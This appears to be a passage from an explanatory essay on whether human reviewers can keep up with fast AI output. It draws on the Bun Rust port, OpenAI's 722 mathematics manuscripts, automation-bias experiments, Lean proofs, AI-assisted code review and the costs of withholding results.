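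The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, Rust left out of the released version a line that Zig would have kept, so a feature worked for the developers but could fail for users. Another reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the port since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of this in his own copy (Willison, 2026).

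The result is impressive, but the conditions were unusually good. The old program already did what the new one had to do, and the tests did not depend on the language, so together they were nearly a verifier. A team building something new has neither such a program nor such tests. The 19 faults also got past a million checks and two reviewers per change, which is roughly what one would expect from the sampling arithmetic for faults that appear only in unusual circumstances.

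### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related mathematical results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. If an expert needed a week to check each family, checking them all would take one person about seven years. In principle, 372 experts could finish in a week, but some of the topics have only a few specialists worldwide.

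Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 for people to read. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's August announcement of an earlier, smaller batch of ten results, all of which the company's model had also put into Lean.

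OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Together these are 2.4% of the 722 papers. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The true error rate is probably higher, since these corrections came so early. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

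Some manuscripts may never get a proper reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others thought the papers were good, and one reader noted that they cited earlier work better than before. In August, Scientific American had reported that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. A proof checker cannot detect missing citations because it only tests whether the proof is valid.

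Even a Lean proof may not match its paper, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies a lemma for which the written paper gives a stronger estimate than the Lean code it cites. Finding the solution took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September, and Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow its working seven weeks later.

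All this fits the outpacing claim, at least for understanding. It also fits the gatekeeping argument, because an unread theorem harms nobody. Mathematicians can leave the other manuscripts for ten years and lose only whatever good the results would have done. The company in He's study, by contrast, was using its unread code.

### When people trust the machine's advice

A review protects people only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that pointed out important events but occasionally missed one. On the missed events, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, even though the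 instruments showed both groups the same information.

Experience helps people check an AI's output, but less than one might hope. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
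|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Chatbots have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% overall, and the others about 85%. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and consult ordinary sources.

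None of these experiments varied how fast the machine worked, so they do not measure the effect of speed directly, but they do show that human reviewers may stop far fewer errors than the organisation assumes. The share of bad outputs that review stops is the share of outputs people review multiplied by the chance that a reviewer notices the problem. If people review 68% of outputs and notice half of the faults in them, they stop about a third of the bad outputs. He and colleagues cite older research on automation that warns of misuse when operators cannot keep up with what they supervise. In that case, both the share of outputs reviewed and the chance of noticing a fault would fall.

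The design of the task affects how well people check a program's output. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the program made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw its answer. The participants liked those versions least. A reviewer with 80 more items arriving every day would have another reason to dislike them, because thinking first takes time.

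### Rationing and the cost of delay

The simplest way to avoid a backlog of unchecked results is to request fewer. If people can check 20 results a day, they can ask only the 20 questions that matter most. They can then read every result, and the system is still useful because its owners get those 20 answers sooner.

Giving up the other 80 results is difficult because it looks wasteful. The company in He's study had set a target for completed requests and would have missed it if it had limited requests to the number people could read carefully. Its measure of success included the extra output but not the loss of human review.

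An organisation can also decide against reviewing outputs because of a calculation that seems sensible. Suppose 1% of outputs are flawed, a reviewer catches half of the flaws, and each flaw costs $10,000. Reviewing an output then saves $50 on average, which is less than an hour of an engineer's time costs. If each flaw instead cost $10 million, a review would save $50,000 on average. A firm that estimates the cost of a flaw from its own past will usually arrive at the lower cost, because it has not yet had an expensive flaw. It may also leave out losses to other people.

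Waiting for human review can also be dangerous. If attackers are already using a software flaw, a repair that sits in a review queue leaves the software's users exposed. A rule that people must read everything before it is used would do harm in such cases, which makes it hard to keep the rule for the cases that need it.

### Proofs and software reviewers

People can also demand output in a form that is easy to check. With a Lean proof, they need to understand only the statement being proved. They don't have to read a million lines of reasoning or trust the system that wrote them. The number of proofs hardly matters, because the checker runs at machine speed. Where people can say exactly what they want, this is the best reply to the claim that a fast system will outpace them, but nobody can write such a statement for a medical recommendation or a plan for an election.

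Other software can check the rest, though with less certainty. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same flaws. Two copies of one model, like Sumner's reviewers, have the same training, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws even when they cannot see each other's reasoning. Checking with a different model, a compiler and a set of tests is safer.

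It is also unclear how much time AI saves software reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of having a lot of code to review. The direction of cause is uncertain, since interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. In the survey, 89% of developers also checked whether the AI's comments on requests they were reviewing were valid, which takes time.

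A Swedish trial of breast screening is more encouraging. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to sort the mammograms of about 80,000 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every image. The AI arrangement cut the reading work by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. AI let the radiologists spend their limited attention where it was most useful, and a person still read every image. Doctors could also follow up the women to find out who had cancer. Without that kind of follow-up, an organisation may have to test its AI reviewer by inserting known flaws and counting how many it catches, which measures only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to insert.

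### Refusal and competition

As a last resort, people can refuse to release a system's output. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and will not release it until they are convinced that it is correct. Supporters of human gatekeeping imagine this kind of review, with no deadline and a real chance of refusal. Outside mathematicians complain that the secrecy makes errors more likely, because five people will notice less than the whole field would.

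The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, and the mathematician Terence Tao shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Such refusals may influence how companies publish, but they cannot keep companies from producing more. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints included an acknowledgement of AI use by August, up from 4% in April, so the queue of results to check no longer depends on one company.

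Competition discourages companies from holding back. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI said it spent millions of dollars on computing to run its best model on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. A company that waits for its reviewers may see a rival publish first, and companies have much more to gain in commercial software than in mathematics.

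Refusal also becomes less reliable as more people can approve an output, because one approval is enough to let it through. If ten organisations have similar systems and each independently has a 10% chance of letting a particular dangerous output through, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A common rule could lower the chance for all ten, but each organisation would have to trust that the others were still reading what they approved.
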